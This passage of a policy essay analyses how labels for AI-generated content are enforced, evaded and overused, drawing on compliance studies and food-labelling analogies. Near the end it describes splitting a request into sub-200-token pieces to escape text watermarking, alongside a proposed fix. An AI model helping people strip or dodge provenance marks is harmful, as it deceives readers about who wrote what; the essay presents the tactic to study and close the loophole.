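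Two kinds of evidence can be much stronger than one. Suppose a style test and a watermark test, each with the error rates in the first row of the table, both flag an article as AI-generated. If their errors are independent, that result is right more than 99% of the time, even when only 2% of texts are AI-generated. The errors won't always be independent, because heavy editing by a chatbot could cause both tests to flag an article that a human wrote.

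Even an accurate detector can't establish whether an article broke the labelling rule. Text that qualifies for the EU's editorial exemption needs no label, and the words alone don't reliably show whether an editor reviewed it. Suppose the detector flags 1,980 articles, of which 1,900 are AI-generated, and editors properly reviewed 60% of those. About 96% of the flagged articles are AI-generated, but a regulator that treated every flag as a violation would be right about only 760 of them, or 38%.

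A flag is therefore more useful for deciding whom to investigate than whom to fine. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act, and the authority could run a detector on the articles to decide which complaints to pursue. Even if the detector were reliable, the authority would still have to question the publisher about who wrote and reviewed the articles, and rely on records and witnesses as food inspectors do.

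The duty on AI providers is much easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a chatbot marks its text by requesting 1,000 long articles from it and running the provider's detector on them. Because the inspector already knows where every article came from, they don't have to estimate a base rate or rule out an editorial exemption. If the detector finds a watermark in only 100 of the articles, the inspector can ask the provider to explain why.

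## Who labels AI content when concealment is rarely caught?

AI detectors can rarely prove that a publisher broke a labelling rule, so labelling depends heavily on creators choosing to do it. Researchers who have counted labels found that most AI content has none. Social media platforms now label many images and videos automatically, but writers seldom disclose AI text, even to journals that require it.

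### When does hiding AI use pay?

A publisher that cares only about money will hide its use of AI if the label would cost more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a label would cost an article €150 in revenue and inspectors catch 2% of concealment. The penalty then has to exceed €7,500, because 2% of €7,500 is €150. If readers disliked AI more and the label cost €300, the penalty would have to exceed €15,000. Stigma therefore makes a labelling rule harder to enforce, while better detection makes it easier. If inspectors caught 20% of concealment, a penalty of just over €1,500 would be enough even if the label cost €300.

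Legal maximums can rule out a fine large enough to deter concealment. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with €2 million in turnover can be fined at most €60,000. If it has a 2% chance of being fined in a given year, its expected fine is at most €1,200 a year, the amount it would lose by labelling eight of the €150 articles.

Some publishers will label anyway, because they think it right or because an employee might report them. Labelling also hurts a publisher more on some articles than on others. A publisher that decides case by case will label a weather summary but hide the use of AI in a personal essay, so labels will be missing where readers would most want them.

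### When does a platform gain from a disclosure rule?

Many creators first encounter a labelling rule on a platform such as YouTube. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when such a rule is profitable for the platform. In the model, the platform first decides whether to require disclosure and how heavily to punish concealment. Each creator then makes one item, with or without AI, and viewers respond to the item and its label.

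A human-made item has a quality of 1 and costs c to make. An AI item has quality v and costs δc, where δ is less than 1. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue and classifies items correctly with probability β. Viewers value a labelled AI item at only a fraction f of its quality. This fraction varies between creators and might be high for a weather channel but low for a diarist. If the platform catches a creator hiding AI use, viewers discount the item by a further factor k, and the platform deducts a penalty p from the item's revenue.

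| Creator's choice | Creator's expected profit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use no AI | 1 − r − c | €20 |
| Use AI and label it | (1 − r)fv − δc | €22 |
| Use AI and hide it | (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc | €28 with no penalty, €21 with a penalty of €18 |

In the example, a human-made item earns €100, AI items are just as good but cost 40% as much to make, and the creator's f is 0.6. The other values come from the paper's diagrams (r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8). The creator hides AI use if there is no penalty and labels it if the penalty is €18.

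A penalty of €18 would stop every creator in the example from concealing AI use. The share who use AI would fall from 71% to 43%, because those with the most hostile audiences would go back to making everything themselves. The platform would earn about 7% more than if it relied on its detector alone, because it would host less content that viewers discount. Creators as a group would earn about 14% less.

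Wu and colleagues found that a disclosure rule benefits the platform only when AI's quality and cost savings are both intermediate. When AI content is poor, they argue, the rule mainly discourages its use without making the platform's content much more engaging. When AI content is excellent, labels lead viewers to undervalue it. If AI items in the example were twice as good as human ones, the most profitable penalty would be zero, and the rule would still cost the platform about 7% of its revenue. As AI improves, a platform's best policy moves from strict penalties to partial enforcement and finally to no enforcement. Platforms may therefore lose interest in enforcing the rule if a government leaves enforcement to them.

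The model probably makes enforcement look easier than it is. It requires the detector to be right more than half the time, which is optimistic for edited text. If the platform caught only 2% of concealment, and a label reduced an item's value to its creator by 7% (similar to the loss of likes on TikTok), the penalty would have to be more than three times the item's value to deter concealment. The model assumes that human creators who are wrongly flagged can always clear themselves at no cost, but *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let creators appeal against such mistakes. The model also assumes that viewers never become suspicious of unlabelled items, however many creators conceal their use of AI.

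### Labels on images and videos

The 33% figure for labelled deepfakes comes from a small sample. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and examined 500 by hand. Of the deepfakes they identified, 43 came from searches for sensitive subjects, and 14 of those had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share for such posts could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%. The sample could also overstate the share if the researchers missed the most convincing fakes.

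Labels were much more common on AI content found through search terms such as "madewithai". People who advertise their use of AI have little reason to hide it, so this fits the expectation that creators label when doing so harms them least. The AI terms in their captions might also have helped the platforms detect the content.

A second test measured how often platforms label AI content when nobody hides its origin. The researchers made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them without removing any marks. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

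| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

TikTok missed both files made with OpenAI's tools, even though each carried several marks. Penalties for creators cannot fix this kind of failure. The platforms also stripped most of the original marks, apart from signals that OpenAI's and Google's tools could still read. Someone who downloads a video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore spread an unmarked copy without meaning to deceive anyone.

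Performance also changes from one audit to the next. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. Instagram labelled 14% of them, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, so its later result looks like an improvement, although the test files were different. YouTube may have become worse at labelling content from OpenAI's models. It labelled all such content in Indicator's test, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, but missed the one OpenAI video in the September test.

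Platforms now do more of the labelling themselves. In an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that automatically publish AI content, creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok 1%. A year later, creators had applied only about 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok.

### Undisclosed AI text in newspapers, journals and campaigns

For text, disclosure depends almost entirely on the writer. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examines 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in summer 2025. The Pangram detector flagged 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. At the detector's measured error rate, about 1% of these flags would be false alarms.

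The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed the use of AI. This 3.5% is not a compliance rate, because most of the newspapers had no obligation to disclose, and 186 of the 200 had no public policy on AI. Even under the EU's rules, some of the articles would have qualified for the editorial exemption. But many editors can't have checked very carefully, because in a separate comparison, 41 of 100 AI-generated articles contained at least one false or invented claim, compared with 5 of 100 human-written ones.

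The exceptions again suggest that publishers disclose AI use where doing so harms them least. Advance Publications, which owns several regional newspapers, discloses AI use in its weather reports. At the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles, and almost none of the flagged opinion pieces disclosed AI use. Most were written by occasional contributors, including politicians and executives, rather than staff. Readers want such pieces because of who wrote them, so a label would be unusually embarrassing. The newspapers may also not have known, since a contributor can use a chatbot without telling the editor.

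Academic journals provide a better test of a rule, because most require authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals (70%) required disclosure. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about one in a thousand, disclosed using AI for writing.

Disclosure has become more common but still lags far behind use. In the first three months of 2025, 0.43% of papers disclosed AI use, while the researchers' statistical estimate of AI use was about 40 times as high. This implies that about 2.5% of the papers written with AI disclosed it. Some authors may have used AI only for language corrections that their journal didn't require them to report, so the compliance rate could be higher. Even so, the requirement appears to have had little effect. Two-thirds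 of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with a policy, about the share one would expect if authors disclosed equally often with or without one. AI use also grew as quickly in journals with policies as in those without. He and Bu caution that some policies may have been too new to affect papers already on their way to publication.

Authors have little to gain from disclosing AI use. Disclosure may make a reviewer suspicious, and an author who says nothing can plausibly claim to have misunderstood the policy. If the journal can't prove otherwise, the author faces almost no penalty.

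Politicians in the United States rarely disclose AI use either. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, looked for AI content from 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. Detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images. Only one campaign website disclosed that it contained AI content. The researchers also inspected 505 flagged images on X and found no disclosure by the candidates or the platform. Some of these images may not have been AI-generated, since the image detector agreed with an earlier study's labels only 78% of the time.

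Most of this non-disclosure was probably legal. State election laws on AI mainly cover "materially deceptive" content, so a candidate can use AI to write a biography or draw a flag without disclosing it. Candidates in states with such laws did not use less AI overall, though candidates for federal office used slightly less. Campaign spending records were not much help in finding AI use. Of 129 candidates who had reported spending on AI tools, the detectors flagged nothing from 48%, perhaps because many tools were for organising calls and messages.

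### Paid posts: an older label that outsiders can rarely check

Influencers have had to disclose paid advertising for much longer than anyone has had to disclose AI. A viewer can't tell whether a company paid for a favourable post, just as a reader can't tell whether a machine wrote an article. The influencer has a similar reason not to disclose, because a recommendation is more convincing if it seems spontaneous.

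In 2024, the European Commission and national consumer authorities published the results of a check on 576 influencers. Of these, 97% posted commercial content, but only one in five consistently disclosed that it was advertising. More than a third did not use the platforms' own labels, such as "paid partnership", and some used vaguer terms such as "collaboration".

Counting posts instead of people gives an even lower disclosure rate. In *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, the economists Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler analysed more than 100 million Twitter posts and estimated that 96% of sponsored posts carried no disclosure. They had to infer which posts were sponsored, so the estimate is less certain than a direct count. They found that the undisclosed share fell only slightly over time, despite stricter enforcement.

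AI labels could fare even worse than advertising disclosures. An advertising deal involves at least two parties and usually leaves a contract, emails and a payment record, which an investigator can ask to see. The brand also has a reputation to protect and can insist on disclosure. A blogger who pastes in a chatbot's answer has no such partner. But AI systems can mark their output automatically, while paid posts carry no automatic mark. Where the AI marks survive, as they often do in images, AI disclosure can be much more complete than advertising disclosure.

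### What does a missing label mean?

If most creators conceal their use of AI, readers learn little from a missing label. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 items are AI-generated and a third of those carry labels. Of the 833 unlabelled items, 333 are AI-generated, or 40%, compared with 50% of all items. If 90% of the AI items carry labels, 50 of the 550 unlabelled items are AI-generated, or 9%.

| AI share of all items | AI share of unlabelled items, 2.5% compliance | AI share of unlabelled items, 33% compliance | AI share of unlabelled items, 90% compliance |
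|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 49% | 40% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 73% | 29% |

The first column of results roughly matches academic journals and American newspapers, where a missing disclosure is almost no evidence that AI wasn't used. If 9.1% of newspaper articles involve AI and 3.5% of those say so, a reader who sees no disclosure should lower their estimate of the chance that AI was involved only from 9.1% to 8.8%. The last row shows that even good compliance may not be enough if machines produce most of what people read.

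Readers who trust unlabelled items because they have seen labels elsewhere are therefore often mistaken. As compliance rises, their mistake shrinks, but the reward for concealment grows. In the earlier example, readers would pay 10 pence for a human-written article and 4 pence for a machine-written one. If they know that half of all articles are machine-written and that a third of those are labelled, they would pay 7.6 pence for an unlabelled article, so a publisher gains 3.6 pence by hiding AI use. If 90% of machine-written articles are labelled, an unlabelled article is worth about 9.5 pence to readers and the gain rises to 5.5 pence. If inspectors still catch 2% of concealment, the penalty needed to deter it rises from £1.80 to about £2.70 per article. A regulator therefore can't relax enforcement once most publishers comply.

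### What happens to people who don't label?

China has published the largest enforcement figures. In February 2026, regulators announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) calls this the first major action China had disclosed since its labelling mandate began. The violations included invented stories and impersonation of public figures, so regulators were probably not pursuing every harmless unlabelled picture.

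Yicai Global (2026) reported in May that Chinese regulators had removed more than 520,000 short videos and penalised over 68,000 accounts since January in a campaign to standardise labels. In March, regulators also told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives a higher number of accounts. The two totals may overlap, so adding them could count some accounts twice. By September, a wider campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua, and app stores were rechecking apps they already listed.

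None of these figures measures how many people comply. Half a million removals could be most of the unlabelled AI content in China or a tiny fraction of it. To measure that, somebody would have to take a random sample of posts, identify the AI content and count the labels, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did in Europe. Enforcement elsewhere has been slower. Gueorguieva and colleagues note a lack of litigation under the American state election laws, so candidates don't yet know which uses of AI a court would consider deceptive.

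*Governance of AI-Generated Content* found that only a few platforms did more than add the missing label when a creator broke their disclosure rules. If that label is the worst outcome, creators have no financial reason to disclose AI use, because those caught hiding it end up no worse off than if they had disclosed it, and those who aren't caught avoid the label altogether.

YouTube introduced an internal system for detecting AI content in May 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found a sharp rise in labels on videos uploaded from July onwards. Creators can remove a label that this system applied, but not one based on more reliable evidence. This protects creators whose work the system mislabels, but it also lets dishonest creators remove accurate labels.

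Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, threatens a much larger loss. Since August 2023 it has required creators to disclose AI use, and it may suspend projects that don't and ban creators who try to get around the rule. Its reviewers can ask for more evidence if a project's use of AI is unclear. *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that projects that disclosed AI did significantly worse than similar projects from before the rule, so creators have a strong motive to conceal it. But a suspended project can lose all its funding, so the penalty grows with the amount at stake. Unlike a regulator reading published articles, Kickstarter can also examine a project before backers' money changes hands.

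In *Meta Will Start Penalizing Accounts That Don't Label 'Realistic' AI Content*, Bell (2026) reported on 2 December that Facebook and Instagram would reduce the reach of creators who don't disclose their use of AI. The effect on behaviour will depend on how often Meta catches them. If reduced reach costs an account €1,500 and Meta detects concealment as often as Instagram labelled the researchers' test uploads, about 82% of the time, the expected penalty is about €1,230. If the creator first strips the marks from the file and the chance of being caught falls to 2%, the expected penalty is €30. The new penalty should therefore work best on people who forget to label or don't know that they have to.

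Meta's decision also tests the model by Wu and colleagues, in which platforms relax their penalties as AI content improves. By late 2026 AI could produce very convincing pictures and videos, yet Meta was becoming stricter. This may be because many of its users still dislike AI content enough for labels to be profitable. Meta may also be responding to legal pressure, which the model leaves out. The EU expects the largest platforms to reduce the risks from deepfakes, whether or not doing so increases their revenue.

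## How do producers rename, reformulate or over-label to suit themselves?

A producer can obey a labelling rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Food companies have kept products just under a labelling limit, declared allergens they could have kept out of the product, and advertised the absence of things that were never there. Publishers and platforms have similar options. Platforms have already put AI labels on genuine photographs, and people have sold machine-written work as human. Abuse of the EU's exemptions is still a prediction.

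### Zero grams that aren't zero

American nutrition labels have had to state trans fat since 2006, in half-gram steps. Under federal regulations (eCFR), any amount below half a gram per serving "shall be expressed as zero". A company whose crackers contain 0.4 grams per serving isn't lying when it prints "0 g", because it is required to.

*Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012* (Clapp, Curtis and colleagues, 2014) covers 4,340 top-selling products. Of these, 391 listed partially hydrogenated oil, the main source of artificial trans fat, and 330 of those (84%) declared zero grams of trans fat. Among cookies made with the oil, 68 of 76 declared zero.

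Some of these products may have contained less than half a gram before the rule existed, so the figures don't prove that companies aimed for the limit, as Chilean cereal makers did. But the rounding hides a lot from people who eat more than one serving, and a Harvard researcher told The Washington Times (2007) that many people eat two or three at a time. Three servings with 0.4 grams each contain 1.2 grams in total, even though the packet states zero.

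A company can't just declare a smaller serving, because the regulation ties serving sizes to official reference amounts. For small items, though, a serving is the number of whole pieces that comes closest to the reference amount, so a company can alter the serving size by changing the size of each piece. Suppose the reference amount is 30 grams and a cookie is 1.8% trans fat. If each cookie weighs 11 grams, a serving is three cookies with 0.59 grams of trans fat, and the label shows 0.5 grams. If the baker increases the weight of each cookie to 12.5 grams and changes nothing else, a serving is two cookies with 0.45 grams, and the label shows zero.

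Clapp and colleagues found products without partially hydrogenated oil in every category they assessed, so manufacturers could have removed it. The FDA eventually stopped relying on the label. Inturrisi and Priddy explain in *Partially Hydrogenated Oils* that from 18 June 2018 the agency no longer treated these oils as generally recognised as safe.

### The EU's exemptions for editing and human review

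Software companies and publishers could avoid labelling by using the AI Act's exemptions for standard editing and for human review.

The European Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. "Minor stylistic polishing" is exempt but a change of style isn't, so a reporter who asks a chatbot to tighten an article can't know in advance whether the result will be exempt. The provider has to use software to decide this millions of times a day, and the safest option is to mark everything.

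Human review counts only if someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text, which means checking the facts at a minimum. The alternative is editorial control, which requires an editor who can approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review, a quick approval or the mere existence of an editorial policy is not enough. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must also be legally responsible for the publication. Their identity and contact details should be easy to find, though listing them in a website's terms and conditions is sufficient.

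Suppose a language model drafts a 400-word report on a town council's budget for a newspaper that meets the conditions on responsibility. Under the Commission's tests, whether the report needs a label depends on what happens to the draft next.

| What happens to the AI draft | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| An editor corrects the spelling and approves the report after 20 seconds | Yes |
| Another AI system edits the report, and an editor checks only the grammar | Yes |
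| An editor checks the figures against the minutes, rewrites two paragraphs and approves the report | No |
| An editor makes the same checks, finds no mistakes and changes nothing | No |
| After approval, an AI tool cuts the report to 250 words | Yes, unless an editor reviews the new version |

Whether a text needs a label doesn't depend on how much of it AI wrote. A report written entirely by AI needs no label if an editor has checked it properly, and neither does the storm warning in the Commission's examples if a public official approves it on the agency's behalf. But a reporter's own article can need a label if AI rewrites it after the last check. A label therefore mostly means that nobody responsible has checked the text, although readers learn from its wording only that AI was involved.

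The exemption could make the rule easier to enforce. In an earlier example, a label cost an article €150 in revenue, so a publisher with a 2% chance of being caught would hide its use of AI unless the penalty exceeded €7,500. If the publisher can lawfully avoid the label by spending €15 of an editor's time on a proper check, a penalty above €750 is enough to make checking cheaper than pretending to check.

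This works only if inspectors can tell whether an editor checked an article or only skimmed it. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to have appropriate policies for human review, and media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures. But a policy doesn't show what an editor actually did. The labelling duty is only four months old, so it is too early to know whether publishers will skim articles to escape it.

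Trans fat labelling was easier for consumers to check than this scheme is, because shoppers could look for "partially hydrogenated" in the ingredient list. An exempt AI article may still contain the provider's watermark, but readers need a detection tool to find it. Some providers open their text detectors only to verified experts, and thorough editing will probably have erased part of the watermark.

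### A softer name

Producers can also keep the ingredient and change its name. Some American food companies listed sugar as "evaporated cane juice" until the FDA advised them in 2016 that the term was misleading.

AI labels leave room for the same trick. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) treats the legal thresholds as the central problem. A March 2026 draft of the EU's code reserved an "AI generated" icon for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting. An "AI modified" icon was for existing human work that AI had partly altered. A publisher who prefers the milder icon could write three rough sentences and ask a model to turn them into an article. Sekwenz concludes that the categories leave such thresholds unresolved. This kind of renaming is also a prediction, but influencers already readily use the softer word "collaboration"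 instead of "advertisement".

### Bread with added sesame

Sesame became the ninth major allergen under American law in January 2023, so manufacturers had to declare it on the labels of foods that contained it. Bakeries that made sesame buns and plain bread on the same equipment also had to keep stray seeds out of the plain bread. Manufacturers considered this "difficult, expensive and impractical", according to iNFOnews' *Sesame is being newly added to some foods*. Some instead added a little sesame to the plain bread and declared it.

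The label on such bread is true, and the FDA has said it cannot forbid the practice. But it can act against a company that declares sesame without adding any. In late 2023, its inspectors found four Sara Lee breads in Phoenix that listed sesame and a Brownberry loaf in Topeka that listed walnuts, almonds and hazelnuts, though the recipes contained none of these. The FDA (2024) sent the manufacturer, Bimbo Bakeries USA, a warning letter, which pointed out that labelling does not replace measures to keep allergens out.

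Bimbo replied that it had not managed to control traces of sesame in some of its bakeries, so it added sesame to everything baked on the affected lines (Henderson, 2024, *Bimbo Bakeries Defends Practice of Intentionally Adding, Falsely Listing Sesame as Ingredient*). The Phoenix bakery used no sesame on its bread line, but Bimbo listed sesame on those breads anyway because they had the same names as breads from bakeries that did use it, and the company wanted one label nationwide. Bimbo told the FDA that it would not change its sesame labels, according to ABC News' *Bakery that makes Sara Lee and Entenmann's pushes back*.

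Bimbo's position has some logic, because an undeclared trace of an allergen can kill somebody, while an unnecessary declaration only makes them choose another loaf. But if every bakery reasons this way, there may be no other loaf to choose. People with a sesame allergy, who had lobbied for years for the label, ended up with fewer breads they could eat.

### Warnings on almost everything

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, has produced over-labelling on a far larger scale. Businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of roughly 900 chemicals that the state links to cancer or reproductive harm. An unnecessary warning usually costs a business nothing, but a missing one can cost up to $2,500 a day. Private groups can sue, keep a quarter of the penalty and recover their legal fees. To defend itself, the business has to prove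 that the exposure was too small to need a warning.

Businesses have responded by putting warnings on furniture and fishing rods, in hotels and car parks, and at the entrance to Disneyland. In 2018, a Los Angeles judge ruled against coffee companies that hadn't warned customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans are roasted. California exempted coffee the following year because the state's scientists didn't think drinking it posed a significant cancer risk.

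People probably stop paying attention to a warning they see everywhere, but most of the evidence is indirect. The best of it comes from California's attempts to repair the law. Since 2018, a full-length warning has had to name at least one chemical. Companies could still use a short version that named none, and many put it on products with room for the longer text, sometimes as a precaution against lawsuits. Rules in force since January 2025 give companies three years to start naming a chemical in the short version too. To name a chemical such as lead, a company must first find out whether its product contains it.

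The law has also changed products. When California listed a by-product of caramel colouring, Coca-Cola and Pepsi had their suppliers change the manufacturing process in 2012 so that their drinks wouldn't need a cancer warning. Makers of potato crisps agreed in a 2008 legal settlement to reduce acrylamide. Researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, later interviewed people at 32 companies, most of whom said that Proposition 65 had led them to reformulate products. Companies have a reason to describe themselves as responsible, and the sample was small. Still, the soft drink case suggests that a warning requirement can protect people who never see the warning, including people outside California.

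The same law can lead to both reformulation and warning fatigue because companies face different costs. A soft drink company with a famous brand would rather change its recipe than print the word "cancer" on a can. A car park owner can't remove the exhaust fumes, and a warning sign won't make drivers park elsewhere.

### "May contain AI"

The AI counterpart of the car park sign is a notice that "content on this site may contain AI". The AI Act sets fines for a missing label but none for an unnecessary one, so a cautious publisher has a reason to label too much. Suppose that leaving off a required label carries an expected fine of €300 and that adding a label costs €20 in lost readers. The publisher would save money on average by labelling any article with more than a one in fifteen chance of needing it, including one that is 90% likely to be exempt.

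Such a notice may not protect the publisher. The European Commission expects the disclosure to be easy to notice, separate from other information, and present whenever somebody first encounters the content. A sentence in the terms of use does not meet these conditions. A visible "may contain AI" above every article would be harder to judge, because the Act requires deployers to disclose that a text has been generated or manipulated, not just that it may have been. The FDA accepts "may contain" on food if a company has used good manufacturing practices and low levels of an allergen could still get in. A comparable rule for publishers would accept "may contain AI" only from those who had asked their freelancers about AI use and kept the answers.

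Platforms have already over-labelled. In 2024, Meta put "Made with AI" on genuine photographs because photographers had used an editing tool that left an AI signal in the file. After complaints, it changed the wording to "AI info". COVID-19 warnings on TikTok were also misapplied. In a study cited by Sekwenz, 37.3% of the videos examined by hand were benign but carried a warning, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but carried none. A label triggered by a keyword or a metadata field is easy to apply, and the platform loses little when the label is wrong.

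Publishers may adopt blanket AI notices, but this is more of a prediction, and stigma should limit the practice. A bakery that declares sesame loses only the customers who avoid sesame, but an AI label lowers many readers' trust in an article. The notices should therefore appear first on texts that nobody chooses for their author, such as insurance letters, product manuals and council websites. Magazines and novelists are more likely to leave the label off when in doubt.

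A publisher that can't find out which freelancers use chatbots could copy the bakers by running every article through a language model and labelling them all, which would make the label true even for articles that hadn't needed one. This would cost almost nothing, and readers who wanted human writing would have less of it to choose from.

### Salt without genes

Some brands sell salt as "non-GMO", although salt has no genes to modify. The claim is true, but it implies that other salt is different. FDA guidance on voluntary labels uses salt as an example of how a statement about genetic engineering can mislead. The Non-GMO Project, which runs the best-known American verification scheme, requires tests of ingredients from crops that are often genetically modified, but even an accurate certificate on salt gives shoppers no useful information.

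A publisher could likewise print "written without AI" on a reissue of a novel from 1985. That would be fairly harmless, though it might make an unlabelled reissue next to it look suspicious, as hormone-free labels did to ordinary milk in one experiment. Farmers grow genetically modified versions of only a few crops, so shoppers can learn which foods to worry about. But a language model can write almost any kind of text, so a true "human-made" label on new writing is nearly always informative, and publishers nearly always have a reason to fake it.

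### Who checks a "human-made" badge?

Several organisations already offer such badges. In January 2025, the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, launched a "Human Authored" certificate for books. Authors declare that a person wrote the text, though they may use AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling and grammar. They sign a licence to use the Guild's mark, and the public can look up certified books in a database. Not By AI, a separate project, offers badges to people who judge for themselves that humans made at least 90% of their work.

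Neither scheme tests the text before awarding the badge. The Guild's certificate is still worth more, because it attaches a name and a contract to the claim. An author who lies has broken the licence and misused a registered mark, so the Guild can withdraw the certificate or sue without showing that the lie harmed any reader. It would still have to prove that the author used AI, with the same drafts, witnesses and detectors that a regulator would have. The 90% rule is harder to police, because nobody has settled whether it means 90% of the words, the ideas or the hours.

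Badge schemes also define "human" differently from the EU. An AI-written report that an editor has checked needs no AI label under the Act, but it wouldn't qualify for a human-authored badge. Readers who see neither an AI label nor a human badge can't tell whether the text was written by AI and checked by an editor, or written by a person who never applied for a badge.

An honest writer who applies for a human-authorship badge risks being publicly labelled a cheat if it is withdrawn after a false accusation. That risk is greatest for people whose style resembles what detectors or readers expect from a machine, including some who write in a second language. If they don't apply, the badge will favour established authors with editors, agents and years of drafts, and the lack of one will count against the people least able to defend themselves.

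Offering evidence of honest work doesn't always clear an artist accused of using AI. In December 2022, moderators of Reddit's main art forum banned the illustrator Ben Moran because they thought one of his digital paintings looked AI-generated. Moran offered to show them the working files, but they weren't interested. A forum ban is a smaller penalty than a fine, but it matters more to an illustrator who finds clients online than it would to a company.

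Platforms' moderation reports to the EU, mentioned earlier, suggest what can happen after a platform classes content as synthetic. Of the roughly 153 million decisions Sekwenz examined, about 130 million were removals, 19 million were demotions and only 1.4 million were labels. Platforms started 98% of the cases themselves. The data don't show that platforms restricted content because it was synthetic, or how many decisions were wrong. But a platform that mistakes a genuine photograph for a synthetic one may remove or demote it rather than just label it.

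### False claims in both directions

Organic grain and honey attract fraud because buyers pay more for the genuine product and have trouble recognising it. Human writing has the same two properties, and people have already passed off AI work as human. In August 2025, Wired and Business Insider withdrew articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard that they suspected of being AI-generated. Wired's article, about couples who married inside the game Minecraft, quoted a wedding officiant whom nobody could trace. Sellers can also misuse an author's name as they would a brand name. In 2023, the publishing expert Jane Friedman found books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written and that appeared to be machine-made.

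These sellers exposed their fraud by inventing a source and using a borrowed name. A more careful seller would have done neither, so we can't tell much from the known cases about how common the fraud is.

Almost all the profit in mislabelling food comes from claiming that a product is better than it is. A farmer gains nothing by passing off organic wheat as ordinary wheat. But a person who appears in a genuine recording may badly want the public to think it is fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of Kamala Harris arriving at a rally in Detroit. The claim was easy to refute because many journalists had been there and had their own pictures of the crowd. It would be much harder to show that a secret recording with only one witness was genuine.

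Legal scholars call the benefit of such denials the liar's dividend. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation regained some support among people who had only read about it, but little or none among people who had watched a video of it. The experiments predate the wide availability of convincing AI video, so false denials of video evidence may work better today. In the deepfake experiments described earlier, a false warning made viewers less likely to rely on a real video confession.

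Labelling rules can help liars in two ways. Sekwenz warns that people may misuse platforms' tools for reporting deepfakes. And once the public expects AI content to carry marks, a politician can claim that a genuine recording is AI-generated and that its maker removed the marks. The lack of a watermark can't disprove this, since many genuine files and many fakes have none.

### Which features of a rule invite which response?

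| Feature of the rule | Response it invites | Example in AI rules | Seen yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold | Staying just under it | The EU code requires watermarks only on text longer than 200 tokens | Predicted |
| One-sided penalty | Labelling everything | Fines for missing labels, none for unnecessary ones | On platforms; predicted for publishers |
| Vague category | A softer name or a flattering claim | "AI modified", "human-made" | Badges exist; abuse of "modified" is predicted |
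| Unverified exemption or claim | Pretending to qualify | Human review of AI text; declarations of human authorship | False authorship yes; sham review predicted |

The 200-token limit is the closest AI equivalent of the half-gram limit for trans fat. A company could build a writing tool that requests an article in ten pieces of 150 tokens and joins them. The article would escape the watermark if the provider treated each piece as a separate text. The provider could prevent this by counting all the text a customer requests for one document, much as a food regulator could count trans fat per packet.

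If legislators replace a sharp limit with a matter of judgement, producers can no longer aim just below it, but those who fear a fine will label anything doubtful. The FDA faces the opposite choice. In February 2026 it held meetings on thresholds for food allergens, which Food Safety Magazine reports could affect both warnings and enforcement. If a bakery could lawfully ignore a trace too small to harm anyone, it would have less reason to add sesame. Scientists can estimate how much sesame causes a reaction, but no experiment can find a harmless amount of AI in an article, because readers who object to machine writing object to how it was made.

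Penalising unnecessary labels would discourage blanket notices, but it would also punish people who made honest mistakes while trying to comply. California's fix for Proposition 65 is gentler, since it lets companies warn as much as they like if they name a chemical. An AI label could have to state what the AI did, such as "AI wrote the first draft" or "AI translated this from Portuguese". Publishers would then have to check that the label was true for each article.

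The exemption for human review needs a different fix. A publisher that relies on it could keep a dated note of who checked each article, which facts they checked and against which sources. An editor who had done the work could write the note in a minute or two. Inventing a thousand notes would take far longer, and an inspector could pick ten at random and ring the sources.

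## Can a government lawfully compel an AI label?

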